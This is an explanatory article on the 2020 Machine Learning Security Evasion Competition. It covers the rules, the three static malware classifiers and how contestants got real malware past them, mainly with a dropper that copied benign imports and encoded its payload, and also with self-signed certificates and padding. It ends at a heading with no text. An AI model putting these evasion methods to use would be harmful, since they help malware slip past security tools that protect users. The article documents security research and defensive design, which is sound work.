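# The 2020 Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition

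## The organizers, the rules and the false-positive limit

The 2020 Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition (MLSEC) was a two-part contest in malware detection. In the first part, in June and July, teams submitted classifiers that use machine learning to tell malicious Windows programs from harmless ones. In the second, in August and September, attackers altered 50 pieces of real malware to make the classifiers label them benign. The altered malware still had to work. Microsoft sponsored the contest, with CUJO AI, VMRay and MRG Effitas as partners. A team from Technische Universität Braunschweig in Germany won the defender track, and a team from the Federal University of Paraná in Brazil won the attacker track.

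Researchers call what the attackers did evasion: altering a malicious file so that a classifier labels it benign while it still works.

### Static classifiers and Windows programs

All the classifiers in the contest used static analysis, which means they judged a file from its contents without running it. Other detectors run a suspicious program and watch what it does. Theorists established long ago that no static method can be right about every possible program. But as Anderson and Roth (2018) stress in *EMBER*, static detection can stop a malicious file before it runs.

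The files are in the Portable Executable (PE) format, which Windows uses for programs. A PE file starts with headers, which record details such as the type of processor the program needs, the size of its code and the address where execution starts. The sections after the headers hold the code, the data, and resources such as icons and menus. One table lists the ready-made functions that the program imports from Windows or other libraries. Some files also have extra data, called an overlay, after the last section.

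A machine learning classifier usually works from features, which are numbers computed from the file. Anderson and Roth built Ember, a public dataset of features from 1.1 million PE files, and trained a baseline classifier on it, also called Ember. The features include the file's size, its header fields, its imported functions, the names and sizes of its sections, counts of each byte value, and measures of how random the bytes look (compressed or encrypted data looks very random). A learning algorithm takes the features and labels (malicious or benign) of many files and searches for combinations of features that separate the two groups. Ember's algorithm builds a long series of small decision trees, each correcting errors in the earlier ones.

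The trained model gives each new file a score, and whoever deploys the model chooses the threshold above which a file counts as malware. Lowering the threshold catches more malware but also flags more harmless software. The true positive rate is the share of malicious files that the classifier labels as malware, and the false positive rate is the share of benign files that it labels as malware. Either rate alone is easy to make perfect. For example, a classifier that labels every file as malware has a true positive rate of 100%.

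None of this requires understanding what a program does. The model relies on regularities in the files it was trained on, so an attacker may get a malicious file past it by making the file resemble the benign ones in those respects.

Most research on fooling classifiers has dealt with images. An attacker can adjust pixel values slightly without changing what a person sees, because nearly any small change to an image yields another valid image. Elastic's *Machine Learning Static Evasion Competition*, the announcement of the 2019 contest, explains that a PE file is a sequence of bytes as an image is a sequence of pixels, but changing one byte can corrupt the format or break the program. The attacker therefore has to find parts of the file that influence the classifier but that Windows doesn't need, such as section names, which the Windows loader ignores. Even additions that look harmless can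 break a file. MRG Effitas' *Machine learning evasion contest*, an organizer's account of 2019, reports that certain malware files no longer ran after sections were added.

### The contests of 2019

The 2020 competition was the second edition. The first grew out of a conversation between Hyrum Anderson and Zoltan Balazs at an antivirus-testing conference in late 2018. Anderson, who co-wrote the Ember paper, was then at the security company Endgame, and Balazs was at MRG Effitas, a firm that tests antivirus products. For the first contest, Endgame supplied the classifiers, MRG Effitas hosted the malware and built the submission site, and VMRay supplied the sandbox, an isolated machine where software records what a file does when it runs. That contest opened in August 2019 at the AI Village of DEF CON, a large hacker conference.

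Contestants received 50 malicious files and three classifiers, and could inspect the code and parameters of all three. They earned one point for each classifier that each file evaded, for a maximum of 150. There was no defender track. One of the models was Ember. The other two, MalConv and a variant of it, were deep neural networks that read a file's raw bytes. The variant could count only evidence that a file was malicious. About 70 people registered, according to MRG Effitas, and 11 got past at least one model. William Fleshman was the first to score all 150 points.

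These were weak targets, and the organizers were open about it. Endgame had adjusted the thresholds so that each model detected every one of the 50 samples, and the price was false alarms. According to Elastic, which joined forces with Endgame later that year, Ember's false positive rate was below 5 in 1,000, while both deep-learning models wrongly flagged more than one benign file in two. The Paraná team, which also competed in 2019, checked this on its own. Ceschin, Botacin and colleagues (2019), in *Shallow Security*, ran the three models over the files of a fresh Windows installation:

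| Benign Windows files | MalConv | Non-negative MalConv | Ember |
|---|---|---|---|
| 448 programs | 71.21% | 87.72% | 0.00% |
| 2,422 libraries | 56.40% | 80.55% | 0.00% |

Nobody could deploy a detector that flags most of the files in Windows as malware. Such a strong bias should at least have made the two networks hard to evade, but Fleshman still got all 50 files past both.

Another contest in 2019 did have defenders. Researchers at MIT's ALFA group organized it with a workshop at KDD, a data-mining conference. ALFA-group's *Robust Malware Detection Challenge* (2019) invited entries for an attack track and a defence track. Verwer, Nadeem and colleagues (2020) report in *The Robust Malware Detection Challenge and Greedy Random Accelerated Multi-Bit Search* that the organizers tested each side's submissions against the other's, and that neither side knew in advance what it would face. Nine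 teams took part.

Participants in the KDD challenge worked with lists of 22,761 ones and zeros instead of programs, so they did not have to produce a file that ran. Each digit recorded whether a file used a particular Windows function. Attackers could only change zeros to ones, on the assumption that adding a function call should not stop malware from working. MLSEC required working files in 2019 but did not accept defences. The 2020 edition still required working files and also let participants enter defences.

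### Organizers, aims and prizes

By 2020 Anderson had moved to Microsoft and Balazs to CUJO AI, a network security company, and they brought the contest to their new employers. Microsoft sponsored it, and CUJO AI (2020) announced that its Vulnerability Research Lab would develop the platform for both tracks. VMRay again provided the sandbox, and MRG Effitas remained a partner.

Anderson wrote in the announcement from Microsoft (2020) that the contest was meant to bring out countermeasures to evasion and raise awareness of the many ways malware can evade machine learning. Anderson also hoped to draw in two groups that seldom met. Researchers who knew how to fool image recognition would encounter a kind of attacker familiar in information security, and security practitioners would learn what protecting a machine learning system involves. The abstract of the organizers' DEF CON talk, AI Village's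 *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2020* (2020), gives a similar motive, noting that ways to bypass malware detection are studied less often than attacks on image classifiers.

Each track offered a grand prize of $2,500 for the winner and a first prize of $500 for the runner-up, both in credits for Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Winners had to publish their methods, which is why this contest is unusually well documented, with written accounts from both sides.

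About 60 people registered. Participants had to accept terms of service on the contest's site. Microsoft's public code repository, *2020 Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition* (2020), provided sample code for defenders and attackers.

### The defender track

Defenders had from 15 June to 23 July. They could use any learning method and any training data. They submitted each classifier as a Docker image, a package that contains a program and everything it needs to run, so that the organizers could start it on their own machines and send it files.

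Microsoft's announcement asked only that defences detect real malware at "moderate false-positive rates". The figures appear in the Paraná team's paper on the 2020 contest. As Ceschin, Botacin and colleagues (2020), in *No Need to Teach New Tricks to Old Malware*, report them, an entry had to meet three requirements on a set of files that the participants had not seen:

- a false positive rate within 1%
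- a true positive rate of at least 90%
- a verdict on any file within five seconds

The 1 per cent false-positive limit was strict for a contest, but a classifier that met it could still be a nuisance in an office. If a company scans 100,000 benign files, a classifier exactly at the limit raises 1,000 false alarms. Ember at its published 2019 rate would have raised fewer than 500, and either of the 2019 deep-learning models would have raised more than 50,000. Now suppose the company also scans 100 malicious files, and the classifier at the limit catches 90 of them, the minimum the rules allowed. The staff then face 1,090 alarms, of which about one in twelve is real.

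A classifier's false positive rate also depends on the files used to test it. Ember produced no false positives on the 2,870 Windows files that the Paraná team tried in 2019, although its developers published a rate of up to 5 in 1,000. Files that come with Windows are a narrow sample of benign software, and programs from small developers or with unusual packaging could well produce more errors. A classifier that passed the entry test had stayed within the 1% limit on the organizers' hidden files, which is some evidence that it would do so on other files, but no guarantee.

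The limit mattered all the more because the defender whose classifier let through the fewest altered files in the attacker track would win. Without a cap on false alarms, either of the two teams that entered the defender track could have won by calling every file malware. With the cap, a defender could not flag a file just for having one of the many odd features that harmless software shares with malware. ESET's *Evading machine learning detection in a cyber-secure world*, a post about one contestant's 2019 entry, gives the example of self-extractors, programs that carry compressed contents and unpack them when they run. Attackers can hide malware in one, but ordinary installers use the same technique, so a model trained to flag all self-extractors would raise too many false alarms.

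There were only two valid entries. The Braunschweig team's PEberus, described in *Against All Odds* (Quiring, Pirch and colleagues, 2020), appeared to attackers as "domumpqb". The Paraná team called its classifier needforspeed. The organizers added Ember as a third target. Balazs had hoped for more entries but thought two was a lucky number given the difficulty, because the track asked people to give away a working detector of the kind companies sell.

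### The attacker track

The attacker track opened on 6 August, together with DEF CON, and closed on 18 September. Contestants received 50 new malware samples that had circulated in the wild. Ceschin and colleagues used antivirus labels to sort them into 30 families, including programs that give an intruder full control of a computer.

According to CUJO AI's *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2020 Results and Behind the Scenes* (2020), Balazs's account of the contest, the organizers chose only samples that all three classifiers detected in their original form and that left the same traces each time they ran in the sandbox. Because of the first condition, all defenders started with 50 detections out of 50. The scores therefore measure only resistance to alteration, not which classifier would have caught more unaltered malware.

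Scoring followed the 2019 pattern. An altered file earned one point for each classifier that labelled it benign, so a file that evaded only Ember earned one point. With 50 files and three classifiers, the maximum was again 150 points.

Contestants had less information than in 2019. They submitted files through a website or a programming interface and learned only whether each classifier labeled the file malicious or benign, with no score to show whether they were getting closer. This is called black-box access because the attacker can't see the model. The exception was Ember, which the organizers had given to everyone to study. Teams could also enter both tracks. The Paraná team did, so it already knew how one of its three targets worked. Balazs later recommended that future contestants enter both tracks to improve their chances.

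Files could be no larger than 2 megabytes, down from 5 in 2019. Balazs says the limit was lowered for performance, since the classifiers had to process every submission. It also left attackers less room for harmless padding. In 2019 Ceschin and colleagues had found that padding worked best against the byte-reading networks when it exceeded a megabyte.

An evasion counted only if the malware still worked. To check this, the organizers ran each altered file in the VMRay sandbox. Its indicators of compromise, the recorded traces of its behaviour, had to match those of the original. This test is sensible but indirect, because it covers only what the program does in the sandbox. It was also the most fragile part of the system. In 2019 it had rejected working files and accepted broken ones, and in 2020 another error in it changed the final ranking.

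Published descriptions of the rules differ on how queries affected the ranking. A query is one submission of a file to a contest classifier for a verdict. Microsoft announced in June that the total number of queries "will factor into the final ranking", alongside evasion rates. Balazs later wrote that the contestant with the most evasions wins, and that the query count is used only to break ties. Ceschin and colleagues describe the rule the same way. If the query count had affected the ranking beyond breaking ties, a contestant with 145 points and very few queries might have beaten one with 150 points and thousands of queries.

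Although the rule only broke ties, it affected how people played. In 2019 several contestants had reached or approached the maximum score, so a tie for first place was a real possibility, and Balazs noticed that entrants in 2020 submitted their files much more slowly and seemed cautious. The rule made the contest a little more realistic, because an attacker who sends a real detector thousands of near-identical files risks drawing attention.

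## The three malware classifiers in the defender track

All three classifiers the attackers faced drew on Ember. The organizers entered a baseline model trained on it, and the Paraná team trained needforspeed on the same data with a different algorithm. Four of the models inside PEberus, the winning system, were also based on Ember. An attacker who understood Ember therefore knew something about all three targets.

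### Ember

Anderson and Roth describe each PE file with eight groups of features. Their software gets the first five groups in the table by parsing the file, which means locating its headers, tables and sections and reading their contents. It computes the last three directly from the bytes.

| Feature group | What it records |
|---|---|
| General information | File size, size in memory, numbers of imported and exported functions, whether the file has a digital signature |
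| Headers | Timestamp, processor type, version numbers, size of the code |
| Imports | The libraries and functions that the program takes from elsewhere |
| Exports | The functions that the file offers to other programs |
| Sections | The name, size and randomness of each section |
| Byte counts | How often each of the 256 byte values occurs |
| Bytes and randomness | Which byte values occur in the orderly stretches of the file and which in the random-looking ones |
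| Text | Number and length of readable strings, with counts of file paths, web addresses, registry keys and the letters "MZ" |

The letters MZ are included because every Windows program starts with them. If they occur again later in the file, it may be a dropper, a program that carries another program and launches it. Anderson and Roth treat this as weak evidence. Two letters can easily turn up by chance, and harmless installers carry other programs too.

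A learning algorithm needs the same number of inputs for every file, but one program may import five functions and another five hundred. Ember handles this with feature hashing, in which a formula assigns each function name to one of 1,024 slots, and the filled slots describe the program's imports. Different functions sometimes share a slot, so the model loses a little information. The original version of Ember represents each file as a list of 2,351 numbers. Elastic later released a second version of the features that adds details of the data directories, which are the header entries that point to a file's tables.

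Ember's classifier consists of decision trees. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about a file's features, such as whether the file is larger than a certain size, and each path through the questions ends in a leaf that holds a number. Ember builds the trees one at a time by gradient boosting. After each tree, the algorithm measures how much the combined output of the existing trees differs from the correct label for each training file, then builds the next tree to reduce the difference. To score a new file, the model adds the numbers from the leaves the file reaches and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. The original model had 100 trees with up to 31 leaves each.

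Suppose an early tree raises the score of any file full of compressed data, because a lot of malware is compressed. Harmless installers are compressed too, so a later tree might lower the score if the file has a digital signature and plenty of ordinary text. Corrections like this make the model more accurate, but they also let an attacker lower a malicious file's score by adding things that are common in benign files.

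In Anderson and Roth's test on 200,000 files, a threshold of 0.871 kept false positives below 0.1%, and Ember caught about 93% of the malware. When they allowed just under 1% false positives, it caught more than 98%. MalConv, one of the byte-reading networks from the 2019 contest, caught slightly less at both settings (92.2% and 97.3%) after ten days of training on two graphics processors. A laptop took 20 hours to convert the features into numbers for Ember and another three to train its trees.

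The test files were fairly easy to classify, as the developers point out. The developers took the labels from VirusTotal, which scans files with dozens of antivirus products. A file counted as malicious only if more than 40 products flagged it, and as benign only if none did, which left out the borderline cases. Elastic says that for the 2018 edition of the dataset, the developers chose files that would be harder to classify.

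Ember was also the most exposed of the three targets because, as CUJO AI notes, every contestant had a copy of the model. Attackers could run it on their own computers, see the exact score and try any number of alterations without using contest queries. A direct comparison with the other two classifiers therefore puts Ember at an unfair disadvantage.

Researchers still use Ember as a benchmark, as *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) notes, and its original developers have helped to build a successor. In *EMBER2024*, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) trained boosted trees on newer files and report 94.48% detection at a 1% false positive rate. They also tested such models on 6,315 malicious files that every antivirus product on VirusTotal had missed at first. On a measure that combines detection with the share of alarms that are correct, where 1 is perfect, the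 general model scored 0.57 with these files and 0.997 in the ordinary test. The score fell partly because the test mixed a few thousand malicious files with about 300,000 benign ones, but the researchers conclude that evasive malware remains a serious weakness. Some of their new features could help against altered files. For instance, the original features record whether a file has a digital signature, and the new ones also record whether its certificate is self-signed, meaning that no outside authority vouches for it.

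### needforspeed

The Paraná team began with a classifier from its own earlier research on Brazilian malware. It had done well on that malware, but when Ceschin and colleagues tried it on the samples from the 2019 contest, the results were "surprisingly bad". After they retrained it on Ember's files, it did much better on the contest's malware but much worse on Brazilian malware. They concluded that developers should train a detector for the region where it will run.

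The team trained the final version on 1.6 million labelled files, which seems to be every labelled file in Ember. The 2017 edition has 800,000, including its test set, and *A Unified Evaluation of Learning-Based Similarity Techniques for Malware Detection* (2026) gives the same number for the 2018 edition. If the team did train on all of them, it had no unused Ember files for measuring false positives and must have used other data.

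The team picked the Ember features that it thought attackers would find hardest to exploit. It left out the byte counts, the measures of randomness and the section names. It kept 26 numbers, mostly from the headers, such as the size of the code and the number of sections. One of them is the timestamp, which an attacker can change without affecting how the program runs. The team also kept five lists of words, the processor type and a field that distinguishes 32-bit from 64-bit programs. Three of the lists name the libraries and functions the file imports and the functions it exports, and the other two contain settings from the headers.

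needforspeed converts each list into numbers with TF-IDF, a method from text search. The method keeps the 300 most frequent words for each kind of list. A word scores higher if it is prominent in this file's list, and lower if it occurs in a great many other files, so a function that nearly every Windows program imports counts for little. The scores depend only on what the file lists. Whether the program ever calls an imported function makes no difference.

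A random forest of 100 decision trees then classifies the file. Each tree is trained independently on a random selection of the training files, unlike boosted trees, which correct one another. Each split in a tree tests a feature chosen from a random subset of the features. The forest averages the trees' estimates of the probability that the file is benign.

The contest's five-second limit also affected the design. The library that the team first used took longer than that to parse some files, so the team switched to the one that Ember uses, which needed about two seconds for the same files. SECRET (2020), the research group's own account of the contest, adds that the limit left no time to extract a program hidden inside a dropper and classify it separately. If the library cannot parse a file, needforspeed labels it malware. An attacker therefore gains nothing by damaging a header to confuse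 the parser, but a harmless program with a badly built header will be mislabeled as malware.

The team tested the finished classifier against evasion using 594 altered files from the 2019 contest, all variants of that year's 50 samples. It had kept these files out of the training data. needforspeed detected 88.91% of them, which the team considered a good result because the same files had defeated all the 2019 models. But the 2019 attackers had designed the files to evade other classifiers, so the test did not measure how well needforspeed would do against attackers who could see its verdicts and adjust their files.

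### The 80% threshold

Ceschin and colleagues write that needforspeed had a false positive rate of 8.5% with the random forest's ordinary decision rule, far above the contest's limit. That rule labels a file benign if its benign probability is above 50%. They raised the threshold to 80% and report a false positive rate below 0.1%.

With the same model and test files, that change should, if anything, have produced more false positives. If the forest gives a harmless program a 70% probability of being benign, the ordinary rule labels it benign and the new rule labels it malware. No file can switch from malware to benign, because a file above 80% is also above 50%.

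The stricter rule can, however, reduce the number of malicious files that go undetected. To get fewer false alarms, the team would have had to require more evidence before calling a file malware, such as a malware probability above 80%.

The code that SECRET published labels a file malware when its benign probability is below 0.8. This matches the rule in the paper, so the paper does not seem to have stated the rule backwards.

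SECRET's account says that the 8.5% came from testing the model with "last year's samples", and the samples it describes from the previous year were malware. Measuring a false positive rate requires benign files, so the 8.5% could be the share of malicious files that the model missed, reported under the wrong name. A stricter test for "benign" would lower that share. But needforspeed missed about 11% of the 594 altered files, which is neither 8.5% nor less than 0.1%, so the team would have had to get both figures from a different set of malware.

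The two figures may also come from different tests, or the team may have changed something else in the model between them. In a later experiment, Ceschin and colleagues measured a false positive rate of 0.1% on applications that come with Windows, and the lower figure may have a similar origin. Neither of the team's accounts settles the question. The classifier passed the organizers' test on hidden files, so it evidently met the 1% limit there, but the 80% rule cannot have caused the drop in its false positives.

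### PEberus

*Against All Odds*, the Braunschweig team's paper, describes PEberus, a system that combines several kinds of defence, each meant to catch something the others might miss. PEberus examines each file using three checks, four tree models, a fifth model of a different type, a set of signature rules and a memory of earlier detections. If any one of these raises an alarm, PEberus labels the file malware.

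The three checks look for content in parts of the file that the program doesn't use. PE files have a lot of this space. For example, sections usually occupy whole blocks, which often leaves spare bytes at the end, and an overlay can hold almost anything. Content in these places changes Ember's byte counts and text statistics without affecting how the program runs. The Braunschweig team uses the term "semantic gap" for this difference between what a classifier measures and what the program does. The team treated suspicious padding as a warning sign instead of trying to build a model that padding cannot mislead.

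The four Ember-based tree models come next. Like the baseline, they are vulnerable to attacks that use benign features to lower the score. But an attacker must now bring all four scores below their thresholds with one version of the file, without adding so much unused content that it triggers one of the three checks.

The fifth model is monotonic, which means that adding features to a file can raise its score or leave it unchanged, but never lower it. Its features are skipgrams, short sequences of items in which gaps are allowed. A simple model of this kind could add points for each skipgram it finds from a list and never subtract any. If an attacker copies a large amount of text and code from a harmless program into a piece of malware, the skipgrams already in the malware still earn the same points, and any new ones can only raise the score. Real monotonic models can be more complicated,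 but they keep this property.

The guarantee covers only additions. The score can still fall if an attacker removes or encodes the telltale patterns so that they no longer appear in the file. A monotonic model also cannot use evidence that a file is harmless, which makes false alarms harder to avoid. The non-negative version of MalConv in the 2019 contest had a similar restriction and flagged most of the files in a fresh copy of Windows. PEberus could use such a model with a high threshold because other parts of the system would catch much of what it missed.

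The team trained the monotonic model on about 22,000 files, far fewer than Ember's 1.6 million. One likely reason is that Ember contains only features, not the programs themselves, for legal and security reasons, so anyone who wants new kinds of features has to collect the programs first.

The signature rules are the most traditional part of PEberus. They are written for Yara, a tool that searches files for patterns of text or bytes known from earlier malware. A rule can miss a new or well-disguised program, but it will match any file that contains its pattern, however much benign content the file also contains.

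Finally, PEberus compares the file with those it has already detected. This check is aimed at the usual black-box attack, in which an attacker submits a file, gets the verdict "malicious", changes something and tries again, perhaps dozens of times. If a classifier evaluates each file separately, the attacker needs only one version that evades it. PEberus can still flag a version that gets past all the models if it closely resembles an earlier attempt that was detected.

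The Paraná team had seen in 2019 why this might work. SECRET reports that altered samples became more similar to one another when an attacker wrapped them in the same outer program and added the same text, and suggests that defenders could use this similarity to detect them. Remembering earlier submissions does not help against an attacker who perfects a file elsewhere and submits it once. This was difficult to do against PEberus, since nobody outside the team had a copy to practise on.

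### False alarms in a combined detector

The any-alarm rule makes evasion hard because the attacker has to get past every part at once. It also raises the false positive rate, because a mistake by any one part is enough to flag a harmless file.

As an illustration, suppose that a detector has ten parts, which is also what one gets by counting the signature rules and the memory in PEberus as one part each. Suppose further that each part wrongly flags 0.1% of benign files and that their errors are independent. A benign file gets past one part with probability 0.999 and past all ten with probability 0.999^10, or about 0.990. The false positive rate of the whole detector is then

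1 − 0.999^10 ≈ 0.00996,

which is almost exactly the 1% that the contest allowed. If each part had a false positive rate of 1%, so that every one of them would just about meet the limit alone, the combined rate would be 1 − 0.99^10, or 9.6%.

These figures come from an example, not from measurements of PEberus, whose parts are certainly not independent. The four Ember-based models probably make many of the same mistakes, and a benign file that two parts flag counts as one false alarm. In the example, the combined rate would be 0.1% if all ten parts flagged the same benign files and exactly 1% if no two ever flagged the same one. But overlap also reduces the benefit of having ten parts, because parts that make the same mistakes on benign files are likely to miss the same malware.

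The designer of such a system has to set each part to raise fewer alarms than it could alone. In Anderson and Roth's figures for Ember, for example, lowering the false positive rate from just under 1% to below 0.1% reduced detection from about 98% to 93%. A combined detector can make up for the loss only if its other parts catch the malware that the stricter threshold lets through.

The 1% limit on false positives also restricted PEberus's memory, which stores only the files that it has labelled malware. If it had also stored files that it labelled benign, it could have detected a run of nearly identical queries, a sign of an attack, even when some of them had evaded detection. The Braunschweig team decided against this because it feared that the extra false positives would exceed the limit. Harmless software also comes in nearly identical files, such as successive versions of the same program,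 and some of these would have been flagged. An attacker who got one version of a file past PEberus could therefore keep submitting close variants, and the memory would flag only those that also resembled a file already labelled malware.

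## The attacks, the scoring error and the final rankings

In the corrected results, Fabrício Ceschin and Marcus Botacin of the Paraná team won by getting all 50 malware samples past all three classifiers. No other entrant earned as much as a third of the possible points. The winners barely changed the malware itself, but hid each sample inside a harmless-looking dropper. The classifiers, which never ran the files, mostly evaluated this outer program.

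### Malware inside another program

The team started with a simpler method from 2019, padding the samples with random bytes and text from benign programs. Ceschin and colleagues report that 36 padded files got past Ember, eight past needforspeed and none past PEberus, for a total of 44 points. The team then returned to the dropper they had built for the 2019 contest, and all 50 files got past Ember. The headers, sections and imports that Ember measured belonged mostly to the dropper.

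needforspeed still caught many of the droppers. The team suspected the carrier's imports, which included a function that droppers often use. Compressing the carrier to hide its imports only made needforspeed more confident that the file was malware, apparently because the model had learned to distrust compressed programs whatever they contained. What worked was giving the carrier the same imports as an ordinary Windows program that needforspeed rated as certainly benign. The carrier never used the extra functions, but that made no difference to needforspeed.

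PEberus had missed 21 of the 50 droppers. Since the droppers were nearly identical apart from the malware hidden inside them, the team reasoned that PEberus was detecting the rest by something in that malware. The team then encoded the malware so that its usual text and byte patterns no longer appeared in the file, and PEberus missed all 50. Neither the monotonic model's guarantee nor the signature rules covered this kind of encoding.

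Treating random-looking data as suspicious would not have singled out the droppers, because most of the original samples already contained sections that looked just as random. PEberus's memory also failed to catch them, although it might have recognized files built around the same carrier. Ceschin and colleagues found more similar pairs among their droppers than among the original samples, but fewer very similar pairs. That may be why the memory failed, although neither team has confirmed it.

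By using the dropper, the team also avoided most of the work of altering malware without breaking it. When the team tried to add imports to finished programs automatically, every malware sample stopped working. The dropper initially failed on one of the 50 samples, a library that cannot start by itself, and the team had to change the carrier to launch it.

### Attacking one's own classifier

The Paraná team had attacked an earlier Ember model in 2019 and had built needforspeed, so only PEberus was new to it among the three targets. "We knew a lot about our model, so it was easy," SECRET says of the needforspeed stage. The team could test files against the model on its own computers and see the exact probabilities. No other team could do this, and needforspeed accounted for a third of the available points.

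The organizers acknowledged this. Balazs, writing for CUJO AI, declined to call the result luck, since the team had submitted the second classifier it defeated. The team's knowledge of its own classifier does not explain the whole result, because the team also got every file past PEberus, which it knew only through that classifier's verdicts.

### Certificates, automated padding and a "64-bit trick"

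Johann Rehberger, who writes the security blog Embrace The Red, heard about the contest in mid-August and entered only the attacker track. He first tried replacing machine instructions with equivalent ones, which barely changed the scores. He then signed the malware with a self-signed certificate in Microsoft's name.

Ember checks only that a signature is present. In an example from Embrace The Red's *Participating in the Microsoft Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition*, signing a file lowered its Ember score from 0.9999 to about 0.30, which changed the verdict to benign. Rehberger had filled the signature with reassuring text, which is partly why it nearly doubled the file's size. The example therefore doesn't separate the effect of the signature from that of the text.

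Some signed files also got past needforspeed, which puzzled its developers. SECRET says that the model "does not use signature data" and suggests that the added text was responsible. But SECRET's published feature list includes whether a file has a signature, so the signatures may have had a direct effect. *Against All Odds* reports that the certificates worked against PEberus on 18% of the files, or nine if the figure refers to all 50 samples. The four Ember-based models in PEberus probably treated a signature as evidence that a file was benign, as Ember did, but an attacker had to evade the other parts of PEberus as well.

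The Braunschweig team also describes an entry that used an automated search to add benign content to the malware, but it never got a file past PEberus. The Paraná team's padded files had failed against PEberus too, which suggests that its defences against added content worked. Neither attempt shows which defence was responsible, because the checks for unused content, the monotonic model and the memory would all have worked against a long series of padded variants.

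Much less is known about the entry from Ryan Reeves, who for a time was the declared winner. CUJO AI says that it relied mainly on a "64-bit trick" and that Balazs was amazed by how simple it was, but does not explain the trick. Windows programs come in 32-bit and 64-bit versions, and a classifier may have learned to associate one of them with benign software. Ceschin and colleagues found something similar in needforspeed, which classified their dropper differently depending on which version they built. Reeves may have exploited the same weakness.

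### Whether the rules allowed droppers

The organizers' slides list droppers as "not allowed / won't function". But the winners call their program a dropper throughout their paper, and it passed the sandbox check for all 50 samples.

"Won't function" may have meant that a dropper would fail the check, because it leaves traces that the original malware does not, such as an extra file and an extra process. SECRET compared recordings of original and altered samples and found them very similar apart from the dropper's own activity, which the check evidently tolerated.

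The rules of the other years don't settle the matter. ESET counts droppers among the methods that went beyond what the 2019 contest allowed, yet the Paraná team used one that year as well. In *All You Need to Know to Win a Cybersecurity Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk on their three contests, Ceschin and Botacin (2021) describe a ban on writing the hidden malware to disk as a "new rule in 2021", which implies that they knew of no such ban in 2020. Mosquera, the 2021 runner-up, writes in *amsqr at MLSEC-2021* that the organizers disallowed droppers and self-extracting files that year and would have disqualified anyone who dropped and ran unmodified malware, but they let contestants run hidden malware directly from memory.

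Balazs describes the winning entry as a crypter, a program that carries malware in scrambled form and restores it when run, and raises no objection. Perhaps the organizers thought that scrambling the malware made the entry more than a plain dropper, but no published account explains the contradiction between the slides and the result.

If the organizers had excluded droppers, the Paraná team's only other reported score, 44 points from padding, would have put it behind Rehberger. The team would presumably have tried something else, as it did in 2021, when it won again under the stricter rule.

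### Five days of false validations

The Paraná team reached 150 points on 6 September, according to CUJO AI. SECRET recalls having three weeks left at that point, but fewer than two remained after that date. The team led until the last hours of the contest, when Reeves overtook it. The maximum score was 150, so Reeves must also have had 150 points and moved ahead on the tie-break by using fewer queries. The organizers closed the uploads and declared Reeves the winner.

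They then waited for the contestants to explain their methods, as the rules required. After Reeves sent in an explanation, Balazs realized that the system had a serious bug. For the last five days of the contest, it had accepted every altered file as working malware, even files that crashed. Balazs had introduced the bug while fixing a smaller one.

The organizers corrected the ranking, and the Paraná team was first again. The error did not affect its perfect score because the team had reached 150 points about a week before the faulty period began. CUJO AI says everyone accepted the new results.

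The correction was fair to the Paraná team, but it is not known how the contest would have ended without the bug. Reeves had been told that the files worked. With accurate results, Reeves would have had up to five days to repair the broken files and might have fixed some of them.

### The final attacker ranking

Ceschin and colleagues give the corrected scores without naming their rivals. Rehberger's blog identifies him as the runner-up.

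| Place | Contestant | Evasions (of 150) | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Paraná team | 150 | 741 |
| 2 | Johann Rehberger | 47 | 162 |
| 3 | Not named | 44 | 150 |
| 4 | Not named | 1 | 78 |

Reeves may be one of the two unnamed contestants, but CUJO AI says only that Reeves was no longer first.

Rehberger's own figures are much higher. Embrace The Red reports 84 evasions and 378 queries on the night before the contest closed, and says the organizers had moved him up to second place because a scoring problem had inflated some results. The gap probably comes from the evasions he added that night, when the system was accepting everything. The first round of signed files had given him about 48, close to his corrected score of 47, and he had then left the contest alone for weeks.

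His query count also fell, from 378 to 162. It should not have changed if the organizers had retested the late files and removed only the broken ones. They appear to have discarded everything from the faulty period, including late files that may have worked, but they have not published how they made the correction.

The Paraná team used 741 queries, or nearly 15 for each of the 50 malware samples, in addition to the tests it ran on its own machines, which the contest did not count. Ceschin and colleagues write that they needed fewer than five queries per sample, and suggest that a real intrusion detection system might not notice so few attempts. They got the lower figure by dividing 741 by 150 evasions instead of 50 samples.

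### The final defender ranking

SECRET gives the number of evasions for each classifier, and *Against All Odds* gives each classifier's relative evasion rate, which is the share of all validated attack samples that evaded it.

| Place | Classifier | Evasions | Relative evasion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | PEberus | 65 | 23% |
| 2 | needforspeed | 165 | 58% |
| Baseline | Ember | 270 | 94% |

The organizers must have counted 286 samples, because no other total fits both sets of figures. For 65 evasions to round to 23%, there must have been between 277 and 288 samples. The needforspeed figures are possible only with 283 to 286, and the Ember figures only with 286 to 288.

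These cannot be the same submissions as in the attacker ranking. The evasions listed for the three classifiers total 500, while those for the four attackers total 242. Even if the second, third and fourth contestants had earned all their points against Ember, the attacker table would account for only 142 Ember evasions, not 270. Most likely, an attacker's score counted each sample once per classifier, while the defender figures counted every validated version of it. An attacker who evaded Ember with three working versions of one sample would earn one point but add three to Ember's total.

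It is unclear from the sources whether the scoring error affected the defender figures. Most of Reeves's apparent successes against PEberus must be missing from the table, because the Paraná team accounts for at least 50 of PEberus's 65 evasions. That leaves at most 15 of the 50 that Reeves needed for a perfect score. The table could still include other crashed files from the last five days, especially in Ember's much larger total.

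The rates probably overstate the chance that an arbitrary attack would succeed, because attackers had good reason to test files on the classifiers first and send for validation only those that evaded at least one. Ember's 94% probably also reflects attackers' ability to practice on their own copies of the model.

SECRET doubted how representative the defender ranking was, because it depended on the skill of the attackers. A single team could change a defender's result considerably. PEberus had 65 evasions, but would have had at most 15 without the 50 that the Paraná team needed for its perfect score. The same team also contributed at least 50 of the evasions against its own defense, needforspeed, which hurt its record as a defender. Without those 50, needforspeed would still have had 115 evasions and finished behind PEberus.

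### Participation

CUJO AI counted about 60 registrations and two valid classifiers. It also counted five attackers who got working malware past at least one model, down from 11 in 2019. Ceschin and colleagues list four, and neither source accounts for the fifth.

The classifiers checked samples 5,654 times. The four attackers in the final table made 1,131 queries between them. Even if each query counted as three checks, one per classifier, they would account for only 3,393 checks. The rest probably include checks from the last five days and from contestants who never got a working file past any classifier.

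## Tests after the contest: antivirus products, retraining and false positives

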